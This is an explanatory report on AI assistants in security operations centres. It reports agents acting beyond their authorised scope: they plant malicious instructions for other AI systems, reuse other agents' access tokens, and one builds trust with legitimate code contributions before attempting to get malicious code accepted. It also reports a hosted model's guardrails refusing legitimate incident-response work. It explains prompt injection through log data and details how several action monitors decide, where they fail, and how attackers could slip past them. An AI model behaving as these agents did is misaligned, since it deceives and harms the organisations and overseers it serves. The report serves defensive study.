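These results seem to conflict with OpenAI's finding that Astra was better than Sol at staying within its authorised scope. Both could be right, since OpenAI simulated ordinary coding work, whereas AISI gave the models hacking tasks with the usual filters off. AISI also warns that Astra may have behaved differently because it detected signs of a simulation. Neither study measured how often an assistant defending a company exceeds its authority, but they show that a capable model can understand a limit and still cross it, so a SOC shouldn't rely on written instructions alone.

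### Instructions planted in security data

Sometimes an attacker supplies the instruction that takes an assistant out of scope. Security logs contain a lot of text that outsiders choose, including file names, email subjects and usernames from failed logins. When the payroll assistant searches the SIEM, it receives this text alongside the analyst's request. A language model processes both as text and has no dependable way to tell instructions from material it should only examine, so it may follow attacker text that resembles an instruction. Security researchers call this prompt injection.

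An attacker could plant text that pushes the payroll assistant towards either mistake. A false maintenance note might lead it to dismiss the alert, leaving the attacker inside. A false policy might lead it to disable the account, so that the company's own defences stop payroll. In both cases the assistant could give a sensible reason and support it by citing a record the attacker wrote.

AISI's July security tests provide evidence that text left by one AI agent can influence others. An agent tried to plant malicious instructions where it reasoned that other AI systems might find and execute them. One agent also left public messages offering to collaborate with other agents on the same challenge, with instructions for reusing its accounts and files. Later agents found and used them. OpenAI also reports that GPT-5.6 Sol reused an access token that an agent built on another company's model had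 left in public view.

AISI counted these as out-of-scope actions and didn't measure how often planted text succeeds. The agents were working on the same challenge, so they had a reason to use each other's material. A SOC assistant is supposed to work against the attacker, and may be harder or easier to redirect. OpenAI says Astra is significantly more robust to prompt injection than Sol, but its overview gives no success rate. A SOC can measure its exposure by putting harmless test instructions into copies of its logs and counting how often the assistant follows them.

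Tracing an instruction back to its origin also helps. The analyst or a rule that the company maintains can authorise the assistant to disable the account, but a comment in a suspicious script can't, however official it looks. The comment is still useful evidence about the script, because an administrator's script would have little reason to contain instructions for an AI assistant.

### Whether a monitor should judge purpose

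There is a natural argument that a monitor has to work out what the assistant is trying to achieve:

1. The same tool call can be legitimate in one case and harmful in another.
2. A monitor that sees only the tool call has to treat both cases alike.
3. It will therefore block some legitimate actions or allow some harmful ones.
4. The difference between the cases is the purpose behind the call.
5. So a monitor has to judge purpose.

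The payroll case supports the first three steps. The same command can stop a thief or carry out the thief's plan, and nothing in the command shows which. But the argument wrongly assumes that purpose makes the difference. Disabling the account may or may not be a good idea, depending on whether an intruder is using it, what will fail without it and who asked for the change. An assistant that sincerely wants to protect the company, if that description makes sense, will still stop payroll if it doesn't know about the 06:00 deadline. The monitor needs facts that the tool call doesn't contain, but they can be facts about the account and the request.

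The opposing view is that a monitor should judge only authorisation and effects. Nobody can observe purpose directly, and the evidence for it can mislead. Authorisation usually leaves a record, and a monitor can estimate effects from the target and the systems that depend on it. Effects also determine the damage. As far as OpenAI's account shows, the model that attacked a real website during Irregular's exercise was doing what its task called for. A monitor that judged only purpose could have let it continue, but a rule blocking connections to outside addresses would have stopped it. Anthropic describes four incidents with the same underlying problem, in which Claude was told it was in a simulation without internet access but was actually connected to the internet.

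This view is more practical, but it has two problems. The first is that authorisation has gaps. In AISI's July tests, the instructions listed the networks that agents could attack and several systems they had to leave alone. As OpenAI points out, the instructions didn't explain how the agents were allowed to use the open internet. When instructions don't cover a case, someone has to judge what the user would have wanted. The payroll assistant told to "deal with it" is in the same position. The safest option is to ask the analyst, but an assistant that asks about every gap won't save much time.

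The more serious problem is that an assistant could pursue a harmful goal through steps that are each harmless and permitted. In AISI's September simulation, Astra sometimes submitted legitimate contributions to a software project to build trust before trying to get malicious code accepted. A monitor that judged each contribution by its authorisation and immediate effects might have approved every contribution before the malicious one. Evidence of purpose, such as reasoning that mentions the later attack, could have exposed the plan earlier.

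The best compromise is to let evidence about purpose make a monitor stricter but never more lenient. The monitor can pause an allowed action because of suspicious reasoning, but it shouldn't permit a forbidden one because of a persuasive reason, since a mistaken or hijacked assistant can produce one just as easily. This approach will still pause some harmless actions, because innocent people and assistants often look suspicious, especially in security work.

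### When a defender looked like an attacker

Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, ran into that problem in July 2026 after AI agents broke into its systems. Its security team had a log of more than 17,000 events and wanted AI models to reconstruct what the intruder had done. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says the team first tried leading models hosted by outside companies, but the providers' guardrails blocked the requests, which contained real attack commands and exploit code. Hugging Face concluded that the guardrails "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker".

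Fortune (2026) reported the refusal without naming the model. DeepLearning.AI's *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* identifies Anthropic's Claude Opus and Fable.

The guardrails' mistake is understandable because attack commands are evidence that a user is an attacker, since most people never send them to a chatbot. But most of the users who do send them can still be defenders. As an invented example, suppose a provider has a million users, including 100 attackers and 900 incident responders, and that everyone in those two groups sends attack commands while nobody else does. Seeing such a command raises the chance that a user is an attacker a thousandfold, from 0.01% to 10%, but nine out of ten users who send one are defenders.

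A provider might still decide to block all 1,000 of them if helping one attacker would do more harm than refusing nine defenders. That decision is defensible on the basis of expected loss, but it doesn't show what any particular user wants. Refusing defenders is also unusually harmful during an attack, when they have the least time to find an alternative.

Explaining the situation wouldn't have solved the problem, because an attacker can also claim to be an incident responder. A provider would need stronger evidence, such as an account verified before the emergency. It could also distinguish requests to explain what recorded commands did from requests to write new ones, though this is imperfect, since explaining a failed attack might help the attacker fix it.

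Hugging Face solved the problem by switching to GLM 5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai that anyone can download and run on their own machines. The team ran it locally and says it finished in hours an analysis that would usually take days. Running the model locally also kept the attacker's data, and the credentials mentioned in it, inside the company. The switch may have meant some loss of capability, since AISI found that GLM 5.2 performed about as well on cyber tasks as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier, but it was evidently good enough for reading logs.

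Judging the purpose of the intrusion would have been difficult too. The Hugging Face team could reasonably have suspected a criminal looking for data to steal or sell. OpenAI later said that its models had broken in to find information that would help them cheat on an evaluation. The team didn't need to know the intruder's purpose to close the entry point, rebuild the affected machines and replace the stolen credentials.

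A company's own monitor can avoid some of the guardrails' mistakes because it has better evidence. It can check that the person pasting a malicious script into the assistant is the analyst on shift, that an alert is open and that the request only asks for an explanation. The hosted model behind the assistant may still refuse. Hugging Face advises that, before an incident, defenders choose and test a capable model they can run themselves. The payroll company could run a simple test by asking its assistant to explain an encoded malicious script from an old case.

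## How a monitor checks an action before it runs

A monitor can prevent harm only in the short time between an assistant requesting an action and the action running. Suppose the payroll assistant sends a tool call at 02:20 to disable the service account. If the call reaches a monitor before the account system, the monitor can hold it, check it and decide whether to pass it on.

### One tool call, from request to verdict

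The monitor first has to intercept the call, and whether it succeeds depends partly on who holds the administrator login to the account system. If the assistant has its own login, it can send the command directly and skip the check. The company can prevent this by keeping the login in a gateway that the monitor controls.

The monitor then turns the call into a standard record. Yang (2026), in *AgentTrust*, defines an action by its type, the tool, a plain-language description, the parameters, the exact command, the session and the time. In Yang's definition, the check is a function:

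(earlier actions, proposed action) → (verdict, risk level, confidence, explanation)

The risk level is one of five, from none to critical. It is separate from the verdict, so a company can rate disabling an account as high-risk and still allow it with a warning.

Fixed rules come next. AgentTrust has 170 of them, most of which look for a pattern in the command's text. Attackers disguise dangerous commands by writing them in different ways, so AgentTrust first rewrites each command into plainer versions. It checks every version and keeps the most severe result, without running the command. When Yang switched the rewriting off, the share of dangerous commands that got through in one test rose from 6.4% to 15.7%.

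The monitor also inspects the arguments, which are the values passed in the call, because the risk of an operation depends on its target. "Disable account" could apply to an unused test account or to the one that runs payroll. The monitor can check whether the account is on a protected list, or search the call for passwords, sensitive file paths and suspicious web addresses.

A risk score combines signals too weak to justify a rule alone, such as the number of steps in a plan. A language model can then read the context, including the alert, the analyst's request and the change records. It might detect the gap in the company's policy on disabling accounts. This step is much slower, so some designs use it only when the earlier steps are inconclusive.

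The check ends in a verdict. Designs use different names for the verdicts, and none of the four discussed here has all five of these, but together they cover the main options.

| Verdict | What happens to the request to disable the account |
|---|---|
| Allow | The account system disables the account |
| Allow with a warning | The account system disables the account, and the analyst gets a note that payroll uses it |
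| Ask for revision | The assistant gets the request back and might propose blocking only the unfamiliar machine |
| Defer | The request waits for more information or for a person's decision |
| Block | The account stays enabled |

A warning doesn't stop anything. If nobody reads the note until 06:00, it has the same effect as permission.

AgentTrust sends an action for review if its own software crashes or it can't reach the language model, but by default it allows any action that matches no rule or risk pattern. Its rules mostly cover developers' tools, such as cloud services, containers and databases, so a request to isolate a server through a security product could easily match none of them. A SOC should change the default to review, at least for actions that change something.

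### Actions that need different verdicts in different circumstances

Rules about single commands can't settle every case, because the right verdict often depends on what happened earlier. Errico (2026), in *Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)*, proposes a standard for monitors that sorts actions by how context should affect the decision:

- **Always forbidden.** Errico's examples include deleting a production database. The monitor blocks the action however good the explanation is.
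- **Normally allowed, but denied in context.** An assistant may have permission to read customer records and to send email. If it reads the records and then tries to email someone outside the company, the monitor stops the email.
- **Normally denied, but allowed in context.** Deleting database records looks dangerous, but it may be fine if the user asked the assistant to clean up some test data. The monitor can allow it or ask a person to confirm.
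- **Deferred.** An assistant starts replacing credentials outside the usual maintenance period, and nothing in the session explains why. The monitor suspends the action until it has enough information.

Each policy has a condition, a decision and a priority that settles conflicts with other policies. The email policy, for instance, applies when the tool is email, the recipient is outside the company and the session has already accessed personal data. It applies whether the request came from the user or from text that an attacker planted, because the condition doesn't include the source of the request.

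Deferral is the most useful addition for a SOC. If the payroll company's change records are offline at 02:20, the monitor can't check whether an administrator moved the payroll job. A monitor that can only allow or deny would have to decide without that information. But an intruder can keep working while a deferred request waits, so the company needs to decide what happens if the records are still offline twenty minutes later.

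The third category is the riskiest because it lets context loosen a restriction. Errico's session context includes tool results, some of which an attacker may have written. It would be safer to loosen a restriction based only on records that outsiders can't write to, such as the analyst's own request.

### Isolating the payroll server

At 02:25 the assistant makes a second request, to isolate the payroll server. *NEXUS* (Hossain, Nipu and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that combines rules with a risk score in an explicit order, so we can follow this request from start to finish.

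NEXUS checks the assistant's whole plan before any step runs. Its rules and argument checks produce a list of violations, each graded low, medium, high or critical. A simple statistical model then gives the plan a risk score between 0 and 1. NEXUS goes through these conditions in order and stops at the first that applies:

1. Two or more critical violations: block.
2. One critical violation and a score of at least 0.75: block.
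3. One critical violation and a score below 0.75: ask a person to confirm.
4. Any high violation: ask a person to confirm.
5. Any medium violation: ask the assistant to revise the plan.
6. A score of at least 0.70: ask a person to confirm.
7. Otherwise: allow.

NEXUS has no built-in rule about payroll. Suppose the company adds a rule that treats isolating any server on its protected list as a critical violation, and the plan scores 0.40. The first two conditions don't apply and the third does, so the night analyst gets a request to confirm the isolation.

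If the plan also included wiping the server without copying its disk, and the company had a critical rule against that too, NEXUS would block the plan whatever its score. If the target were an ordinary laptop, there would probably be no violation, and the isolation would go ahead.

This order limits the damage a bad score can do. Whatever the score, NEXUS blocks a plan with two critical violations and never allows one with a medium or worse violation. The score mainly determines whether NEXUS blocks a plan with one critical violation or asks for confirmation. In a test on 128 synthetic plans, adding the score changed 35 verdicts from "confirm" to "block", all correctly. This raised the share of plans that got exactly the right verdict from 36.7% to 64.1%, but NEXUS didn't detect any more unsafe plans.

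The score also doesn't account for what the server does or when payroll runs. Its nine inputs describe the plan, including the number of steps, the estimated cost and whether any step is irreversible. The isolation request would therefore get the same score at 02:25 as at 07:00, when a mistake would do far less harm. The company has to write the deadline into the rule.

The outcome also depends heavily on how the company grades each violation. A single high violation always leads to a question, while a single critical one can lead to a block. People find it hard to tell high and critical violations apart. In one of Yang's tests, AgentTrust assigned a different risk level from the test's label in 73 cases, and about 35 of these were disagreements between "high" and "critical".

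### Using a small model for the clear cases

NEXUS's score is fast because it doesn't read text. TokenWall, the monitor presented in *Token-Flow Firewall* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), instead uses a small language model to read each request and a larger one for the difficult cases. It is designed for personal AI agents that keep memories between sessions, and it checks text that is about to enter the agent's memory, change whom the agent acts for, or leave through a tool.

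After a few fixed rules, the small model proposes a verdict and scores the request's risk and its own uncertainty from 0 to 1. The paper publishes the thresholds for accepting that verdict, including these:

| Small model's verdict | Risk | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Allow | 0.20 or less | 0.25 or less |
| Defer to a person | 0.55 or more | 0.35 or less |
| Block | 0.75 or more | 0.30 or less |

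If the small model's scores don't meet the thresholds, the larger model can make the final decision. For example, if the small model gave the payroll isolation a risk of 0.60 and an uncertainty of 0.50, the uncertainty would be too high for the small model to decide. Some kinds of request, such as irreversible ones, can also go to the larger model.

These scores aren't probabilities, and small differences between them can matter a lot. Wang and colleagues grouped test attacks by the small model's uncertainty. Without the larger model, none of the 10 attacks with uncertainty below 0.2 would have succeeded, but 16 of the 21 between 0.2 and 0.4 would have. The threshold for allowing a request, 0.25, falls within this higher range. The full system let only four of those 21 attacks succeed, so it depended heavily on the larger model.

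The small model helped mainly by saving time. With it, TokenWall sent about 16% of attack cases to the larger model and took an average of 16.9 seconds per case. Without it, TokenWall sent 94% to the larger model and took about 75 seconds per case.

TokenWall can also rewrite a request, for instance by removing a password from a script before the assistant uploads it. Rewriting preserves more of the assistant's work than blocking does. But the small model's rewrites left the attack usable in a third of the cases tested, so a rewritten request needs another check.

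### What the tests found

Errico aimed to define what a monitor must do, not build one, so AARM has no test results, unlike the other three designs.

| Monitor and test | Harmful cases missed | Harmless cases flagged | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yang's AgentTrust, rules only: 300 developer actions | 5.4% | 2.3% | 1.7 milliseconds |
| AgentTrust, rules and a language model: the same actions | 0.8% | 9.0% | 1.5 seconds |
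| Hossain and colleagues' NEXUS: 128 synthetic plans | 6 of 103 | 1 of 25 | 0.2 milliseconds |
| NEXUS: 200 plans written to avoid its rules' vocabulary | Between 6% and 21% | 16 of 35 | 0.2 milliseconds |
| Wang and colleagues' TokenWall: 88 attacks and 38 harmless cases | 11 of 88 | 1 of 38 | 16.9 seconds for attacks, 0.7 seconds for harmless cases |

None of the three studies was designed to test an assistant working in a SOC. Yang used actions from software development, Wang and colleagues used actions from personal assistants, and Hossain and colleagues used invented plans from several fields. The rates could be very different for an assistant that isolates servers and disables accounts.

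The tests also favour the designs in some ways. Yang both wrote the rules and labelled the 300 actions. A further 630 actions gave similar results, but Yang had added rules after seeing which of them AgentTrust got wrong, so those results don't show how it handles unfamiliar commands.

NEXUS's harder test is more informative because the plans in it didn't use the words the rules look for. False alarms rose from 4% to 46% on that test. The paper's figures conflict on how many unsafe plans NEXUS missed. The miss rate would be 6% based on its recall, 21% based on its "unsafe-allow rate", and 14% (23 of 165) based on its table of verdicts.

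An attack can also count as "caught" when the monitor only asked a person to decide. Of the 88 attacks on TokenWall's agent, the system refused 48, deferred 29 to a person and failed to stop 11. If the person had approved every deferred request, 40 attacks would have succeeded instead of 11. NEXUS has the same weakness. In its harder test, it blocked only 30 of the 71 plans it should have blocked and sent 35 others for confirmation.

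The delays are small compared with an investigation that takes over an hour. But a 17-second delay isn't negligible during an attack, because the fastest intruder in CrowdStrike's figures spread to a second machine in 27 seconds.

### Safe by judgement and safe by luck

A lack of incidents so far is weak evidence that a company's assistant doesn't need a monitor, because the assistant may not have encountered anything dangerous.

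*AGENTS4D* (Zhou, Ke and colleagues, 2026) presents a test that makes this distinction. The researchers took ordinary office tasks and planted a harmful instruction in one place, such as a file, a web page or the agent's memory. They ran 328 of these cases on 20 combinations of language model and agent software, 6,560 runs in total. In 68% of the runs, the agent did something the researchers had defined in advance as unsafe.

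The safe runs fall into three groups. In the first, the agent recognised the risk and took a protective step. In the second, it came across the planted instruction and did nothing unsafe, but nothing in the records confirms that it recognised the risk. In the third, nothing confirms that it came across the instruction.

The published rates imply about 1,430 runs in the first two groups combined and about 540 in the third. More than a quarter of the safe runs may have been safe only because the agent never opened the wrong file. Excluding those runs and the inconclusive ones raises the unsafe share from 68% to about 76%. Even 76% may be too low, since some agents in the second group could have ignored the instruction by chance.

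The payroll assistant could also be safe by luck. If an attacker planted a comment in the script, an assistant that closes the alert without decoding the script will never see the comment, but it will look as safe as one that read the comment and reported it. A SOC can tell the two apart by checking the logs for whether the assistant decoded the script.

An analyst also can't tell whether an agent acted safely by checking whether it finished the task. In Zhou and colleagues' test, 97% of the unsafe runs still produced the document or other result that the user had asked for.

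### Five harmful actions among 10,000

Harmful actions are probably much rarer in ordinary work than in these tests, so a larger share of alarms would be false. Suppose the payroll company's assistants take 10,000 actions a day, five of them harmful. A monitor catches 95% of the harmful actions and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones.

| | Number per day | Share flagged | Alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
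| Harmful actions | 5 | 95% | 4.75 |
| Harmless actions | 9,995 | 1% | 99.95 |
| Total | 10,000 | | About 105 |

Fewer than five of the 105 alarms are real. Analysts already have this problem with security alerts, and the company has now recreated it with its own monitor.

Better detection would help little, because even a monitor that caught every harmful action would add only one real alarm every four days. Reducing the false alarm rate from 1% to 0.1% would cut the total to about 15 alarms a day, about a third of them real.

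On these assumptions, AgentTrust's rules would raise about 230 false alarms a day at the rate Yang measured on the 300 developer actions. Adding the language model would increase that to about 900 and catch one more harmful action roughly every four days. That is about 2,900 extra false alarms for each extra catch, which the "0.8% missed" figure doesn't reflect. The combination could still be worthwhile if the harm were severe enough, and Yang recommends it where mistakes have serious consequences.

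The published tests are too small to predict how many false alarms a busy SOC would get. TokenWall let through 37 of 38 harmless cases, which is compatible with a true false-alarm rate well below 1% or above 10%. At 10,000 actions a day, that could mean fewer than 100 false alarms or more than 1,000. To show with reasonable confidence that a monitor wrongly flags fewer than one action in 1,000, a team would need to run about 3,000 harmless actions through it with no false alarms. A SOC can collect that many from its own logs in a day.

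A risk score also means something different when harmful actions are rare. Hossain and colleagues calibrated NEXUS's score so that about 75% of plans with a score of 0.75 would be unsafe. But around 80% of their test plans were unsafe, so a score of 0.75 marked a plan as slightly safer than average. If the score reflected the same strength of evidence in a workplace where five in 10,000 actions were harmful, a plan with that score would have about a 1 in 2,700 chance of being unsafe. The company would have to recalibrate the score on its own records before using it as a probability.

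One remedy is to check fewer actions closely. Most of what a SOC assistant does is search logs. If simple rules let 9,800 routine searches through and all five harmful actions are among the other 200, the same monitor would raise about seven alarms a day, nearly five of them real. But the rules have to send the monitor any search that could do harm, such as one that collects every employee's bank details, because the monitor never examines what the rules let through.

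Another remedy is to have a second monitor check every alarm. If it were as accurate as the first and made unrelated mistakes, about 5.5 alarms a day would remain, 4.5 of them real. In practice the mistakes will overlap, because almost any monitor is likely to flag an administrator's encoded script. The second check will therefore remove fewer false alarms than calculated.

### Fixed rules and model judges

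With fixed rules, the same request always gets the same verdict, an engineer can find the rule responsible, and the check takes a few milliseconds at most. A language model acting as a judge can handle situations that nobody wrote a rule for.

Rules catch only the actions they cover. Yang tried a list of 50 simple patterns on the 300 developer actions. It raised no false alarms but missed 88% of the actions it should have blocked. AgentTrust's 170 rules did far better, but somebody has to keep extending them as tools change.

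Rules also fail when a harmful request and a harmless one use the same tools. Hossain and colleagues tested NEXUS on 176 harmful tasks and 176 harmless ones, which often used the same tools, without giving it the user's request. Its precision and recall imply that it flagged about 124 of the harmful tasks and about 120 of the harmless ones, so it barely distinguished between them. Adding the risk score to the rules made no difference.

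In the one direct comparison, a model judge did better than NEXUS on unfamiliar cases. On NEXUS's harder test, OpenAI's GPT-4o chose the right verdict for 55.5% of plans and NEXUS for 43.5%. GPT-4o took about 1.2 seconds per plan. It was still wrong almost half the time, though it is an old model and current ones may do better.

A model judge's accuracy can also depend heavily on its setup. When Yang gave DeepSeek-V3 a short prompt asking for a safety verdict, it wrongly flagged 7.5% of harmless actions. The same model wrongly flagged 96% inside NeMo Guardrails, a system designed mainly for moderating chatbots. Even in the combined version of AgentTrust, the model flagged routine work such as copying files to a test server, because it had no information about which servers were for testing.

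The more worrying weakness is that an attacker may manipulate the judge. When the judge reads the payroll script, it also reads any instructions the attacker put there, and these may mislead it as well as the assistant. Restricting what the judge reads offers some protection. Wang and colleagues use only trusted information to tell TokenWall's small model what the user wants, and treat retrieved documents as evidence. But the attacks in their test targeted the agent rather than the monitor, so the results don't show how well the small model would resist text written to fool it.

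A persuasive document can't sway rules that take only the proposed action as input. Hossain and colleagues tested NEXUS on 100 unsafe plans accompanied by five kinds of planted text, including polite requests and false claims of urgency. NEXUS stopped all 100 and flagged none of the 100 harmless plans, and its rules alone produced the same results. But the unsafe step was visible in every unsafe plan. An attacker who wants payroll to fail can get the assistant to propose an ordinary isolation command, which looks the same as a legitimate one.

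As with evidence about purpose, the model should probably be able to tighten the rules' verdict but not relax it. In Yang's combined version, a block from the rules is final, and otherwise the more severe of the two verdicts applies. If an attacker fools the model into approving everything, the rules still protect the company.

Using the model adds false alarms. In a small trial, Yang reduced them by consulting the model only when the rules had already produced a warning or a request for review. This kept about 80% of the reduction in missed actions, with about 30% of the added false alarms. But the model then doesn't check actions that the rules allow outright. The model would check the payroll isolation only if the company had written a rule for protected servers or had set the monitor to review any unrecognised change.

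## When an assistant decides on missing evidence

A monitor that checks commands may find nothing wrong when the assistant closes an alert, but whether closing it is safe depends on the evidence behind the decision. At 02:15 the payroll assistant might write "No suspicious activity found" and close the alert after a thorough search, a search of the wrong log, a search that crashed, or no search at all.

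### Four situations behind "nothing found"

The best reason to dismiss an alert is evidence that the activity has a legitimate explanation. In the payroll case, this could be a change record showing that an administrator moved the payroll job to the unfamiliar machine yesterday.

A search that ran and found nothing is usually weaker evidence than one that found something. Suppose the assistant looks for the same encoded script on other machines and gets no results. That is reassuring only if an intruder would normally have spread the script by now and the other machines send their logs to the SIEM.

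Missing evidence is information that could change the decision but that the assistant hasn't obtained. If a search fails, perhaps because the query timed out, or if the assistant never runs one, it learns nothing about the other machines. Evidence can also be missing after a search that returns no results, if the search covered only part of what mattered.

Bayes' rule shows how much each search result should change the assistant's estimate that an alert is an attack. Suppose that 10% of 1,000 alerts like the payroll one are attacks, and that the search comes back empty in 95% of the benign cases. These figures and the others in this table are invented.

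| Result | Attacks with this result | Benign cases with this result | Chance of an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| A change record explains the login | 1 of 100 | 450 of 900 | 0.2% |
| Empty, from a search that reveals 90% of attacks | 10 of 100 | 855 of 900 | 1.2% |
| Empty, from a search that reveals 30% of attacks | 70 of 100 | 855 of 900 | 7.6% |
| The search failed | 5 of 100 | 45 of 900 | 10% |
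| The assistant never searched | 100 of 100 | 900 of 900 | 10% |

The two empty searches would look identical to the assistant, but an attack is more than six times as likely after one as after the other. To tell them apart, the assistant has to know what each search could have found.

A failed search leaves the chance of an attack at 10% only if searches fail equally often in attacks and benign cases. Intruders sometimes switch off logging, which can make a search fail. If the search failed in 20% of attacks and 5% of benign cases, a failure would raise the chance to about 31%.

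Repeating a weak search may not help much either. If three searches each reveal 30% of attacks and miss attacks independently of one another, three empty results would lower the chance of an attack to about 4.3%. If all three read the same incomplete log, the chance would stay at 7.6%.

### How much evidence a dismissal needs

The payroll server is valuable enough that even a 1.2% chance of an attack matters. Suppose having an analyst investigate the alert costs $100 and would prevent a $200,000 loss if the attack is real. Dismissing the alert then makes sense only if the chance of an attack is below 0.05%.

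No single result in the table meets that standard. The change record and an empty result from the better search would meet it together, because they lower the chance to about 0.02% if they are independent. For a laptop where a missed attack costs $20,000, the threshold is 0.5%, so the change record alone would be enough.

This is why the assistant needs stronger evidence to dismiss an alert than to escalate it to a person. But the standard can't be so strict that the assistant escalates everything. Once analysts have more alerts than they can handle, each extra one delays another, so escalating it costs more than $100. Most alerts also start out much less likely to be attacks than the payroll alert, so the assistant needs less evidence to dismiss them.

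### Five methods that had to find their own evidence

Tsegai and colleagues built ALERT-BENCH to test how assistants gather evidence on their own. They replayed four days of recorded logs into Wazuh, an open-source SIEM, and sampled 1,247 of the resulting alerts. An intruder's activity had caused 225 of them, and the other 1,022 were benign. The assistant received one alert at a time and could search the SIEM for related alerts, follow an address or username through the logs, count events and look for unusual patterns. It then had to dismiss the alert or pass it on.

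All five methods used OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and the same search tools, but they organised the investigation differently.

| Method | How it investigates | Attacks missed |
|---|---|---|
| Direct-Prompt | Makes up to three searches and decides in one pass | 40.4% |
| ReAct | Uses each result to choose the next search, up to five | About 52% |
| Self-Consistency | Runs three ReAct investigations and takes the majority verdict | 54.2% |
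| Self-Refine | Investigates, then criticises and revises its own decision | About 51% |
| Chain-of-Verification | Investigates, then writes and answers questions to check its decision | 70.2% |

The two approximate rates are inferred from the paper's other counts. Direct-Prompt, the simplest method, did best and was the cheapest, using about 5,000 tokens per alert (tokens are the word fragments that models process and providers charge for). Chain-of-Verification used about 33,000 and missed the most attacks.

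At least one of the five methods escalated 199 of the 225 attacks, and all five missed the other 26. A SOC that ran every method and escalated any alert that at least one flagged would have missed only those 26 attacks (11.6%), but it would have sent 27% of alerts to analysts and paid for five investigations of each alert.

**Empty searches.** ReAct dismissed 98.6% of attacks when none of its searches returned a record, compared with 30.3% when at least one did. Four of the five methods dismissed at least 88% of attacks after finding nothing, and the fifth, Direct-Prompt, dismissed 80%. Further empty results made dismissal more likely. ReAct escalated 86.5% of attacks when no search came back empty, but only 11.9% after two empty searches.

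Across the five methods, the assistants made 1,148 dismissals after investigations that had retrieved nothing, and 211 of these (18.4%) were of attacks. Attacks made up 18.0% of the whole sample, so finding nothing barely changed the chance that an alert was an attack, as happens when a search reveals hardly any attacks. The assistants still treated it as a reason to close the alert.

The empty results may not have caused the dismissals, because a single odd web request may both leave few traces and look harmless. In 391 of the 602 cases where a method dismissed an attack, it had retrieved some records, so empty searches don't explain most of the misses.

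Asking the model to check its own decisions made them less accurate overall. Self-Refine changed 95 decisions, correcting 16 and making 79 correct ones wrong. Chain-of-Verification corrected 25 and made 132 correct ones wrong.

The Self-Refine review increased false alarms from 8 to 65, while the Chain-of-Verification review reversed correct decisions and reduced the number of attacks caught from 121 to 67. In 74 of Self-Refine's 95 changes, the model had retrieved no new record and had only reinterpreted what it already had.

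**Effort before dismissal.** None of the methods consistently searched more before dismissing an alert than before escalating it to a person. The average number of searches before a dismissal was between 14% lower and 25% higher than before an escalation. Four of the five methods averaged fewer successful searches, meaning ones that returned records, before a dismissal. ReAct, for example, averaged 0.92 before a dismissal and 1.24 before an escalation. Some of this gap is expected, because a search that finds an attack is both successful and a reason to escalate. Even so, a dismissal should have more successful searches behind it than an escalation, because it ends the investigation.

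### How AIDA handles a gap in the evidence

Tsegai and colleagues then designed an assistant called AIDA to avoid these mistakes. It divides the work between an investigator, an executor, a challenger and a judge, which share a ledger. They can add entries to the ledger but can't change or delete earlier ones. On the payroll alert, it would work like this:

1. The investigator requests a search, such as all logins by the service account in the past week.
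2. The executor runs it. The executor is ordinary software with no language model, and it retries temporary failures. It then records the matching records, an empty result or a failed call, so nobody can confuse the last two.
3. After at most five searches, the investigator has to propose a decision and cite the ledger entries that support it. Suppose it proposes dismissal because no other machine ran the script.
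4. The challenger reads the alert, the proposal and the evidence, but not the investigator's private reasoning. It can object that the evidence contradicts the proposal or that something specific is missing. Here it might object that nobody has checked whether an administrator moved the payroll job.
5. The judge compares the proposal and the objection with the evidence. It either decides or orders another round of searches and specifies what to look for. After the third round it has to decide.

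The challenger doesn't see the investigator's reasoning because the self-review results suggest that models are poor at critiquing their own arguments.

The judge needs concrete evidence of malicious activity to pass an alert on. To dismiss one, it needs either evidence that explains the activity as benign or an investigation complete enough to justify closing the alert, and a few empty searches aren't enough by themselves.

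An alert can fail both standards, and AIDA has no verdict for that case. If the change records are still offline after three rounds, the judge must choose a verdict anyway. It is instructed to report a confidence below 0.5 when more evidence would have been preferable, so a SOC could send every case below 0.5 to a person.

The judge's instructions also have a loophole. They allow dismissal if the alert itself contains no sign of attack tools, reconnaissance or unusual behaviour. The payroll alert wouldn't qualify because of the encoded script, but a thief who logs in with a stolen password from a familiar machine could produce an alert with none of these signs.

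### Where AIDA's improvement came from

On the same 1,247 alerts and with the same model, AIDA missed seven attacks, a false-negative rate of 3.1%. It sent 18.4% of alerts to analysts, compared with 8.5% to 14.0% for the five methods. Attacks made up 18.0% of the sample, so nearly all of AIDA's escalations were justified. AIDA took 12.7 seconds and cost about $0.11 per alert, while the cheapest of the five methods cost less than $0.02.

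AIDA ran an average of 4.79 searches before dismissing an alert, compared with 2.27 before passing one on. In every attack investigation, at least one search returned records before AIDA reached a verdict. Ten of these investigations also included a search that returned none, and four of AIDA's seven misses were among those ten.

The low false-negative rate doesn't come from the challenger or the judge. The judge overruled the investigator 31 times and was right every time, but each time it stopped a benign alert from going to an analyst. It never escalated an attack that the investigator wanted to dismiss. GPT-4.1 also finished every investigation in the first round, so the step that orders more evidence was never used in the main test.

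A smaller test on 300 alerts, 54 of them attacks, removed the roles one at a time. The paper's rates correspond to these counts.

| Version | Attacks missed | False alarms | Tokens per alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investigator alone | 4 | 5 | 6,737 |
| Investigator and challenger, with the challenger deciding | 3 | 9 | 14,589 |
| Investigator and judge | 2 | 4 | 15,383 |
| All three | 4 | 1 | 36,988 |

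Removing the judge made the results measurably worse, mainly by adding false alarms. Adding the challenger to the investigator and judge reduced false alarms from four to one, but two more attacks got through and token use more than doubled. The differences in false alarms and missed attacks are small enough that they could be chance, so the test didn't establish that the challenger helps. A SOC that cares most about missed attacks would have little reason to add the challenger on this evidence.

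The investigator alone did nearly as well as the full system, so its instructions may account for much of the improvement. They describe dismissing an alert as the higher-stakes decision and recommend trying different search terms or time windows when a search returns nothing. They also warn that during reconnaissance, the only sign of an attack may be in the alert itself, such as the web address requested.

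That last instruction suits this test unusually well because nearly all the test's attacks were probes of a web server. Tsegai and colleagues adjusted the instructions using 170 other alerts from the same scenario, so the test used new alerts about a familiar type of attack. They didn't separate the effect of the instructions from the effects of the investigator's other features. A team could try similar instructions on its existing assistant before building a four-role system.

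### How far the 3.1% applies elsewhere

AIDA missed three of the 220 web-server probes and four of the five other attacks. It dismissed all three alerts about an intruder scanning for network services and one of the two about an intruder gaining administrator rights. Five alerts are far too few to estimate a miss rate, but the payroll alert resembles those five more than the web probes.

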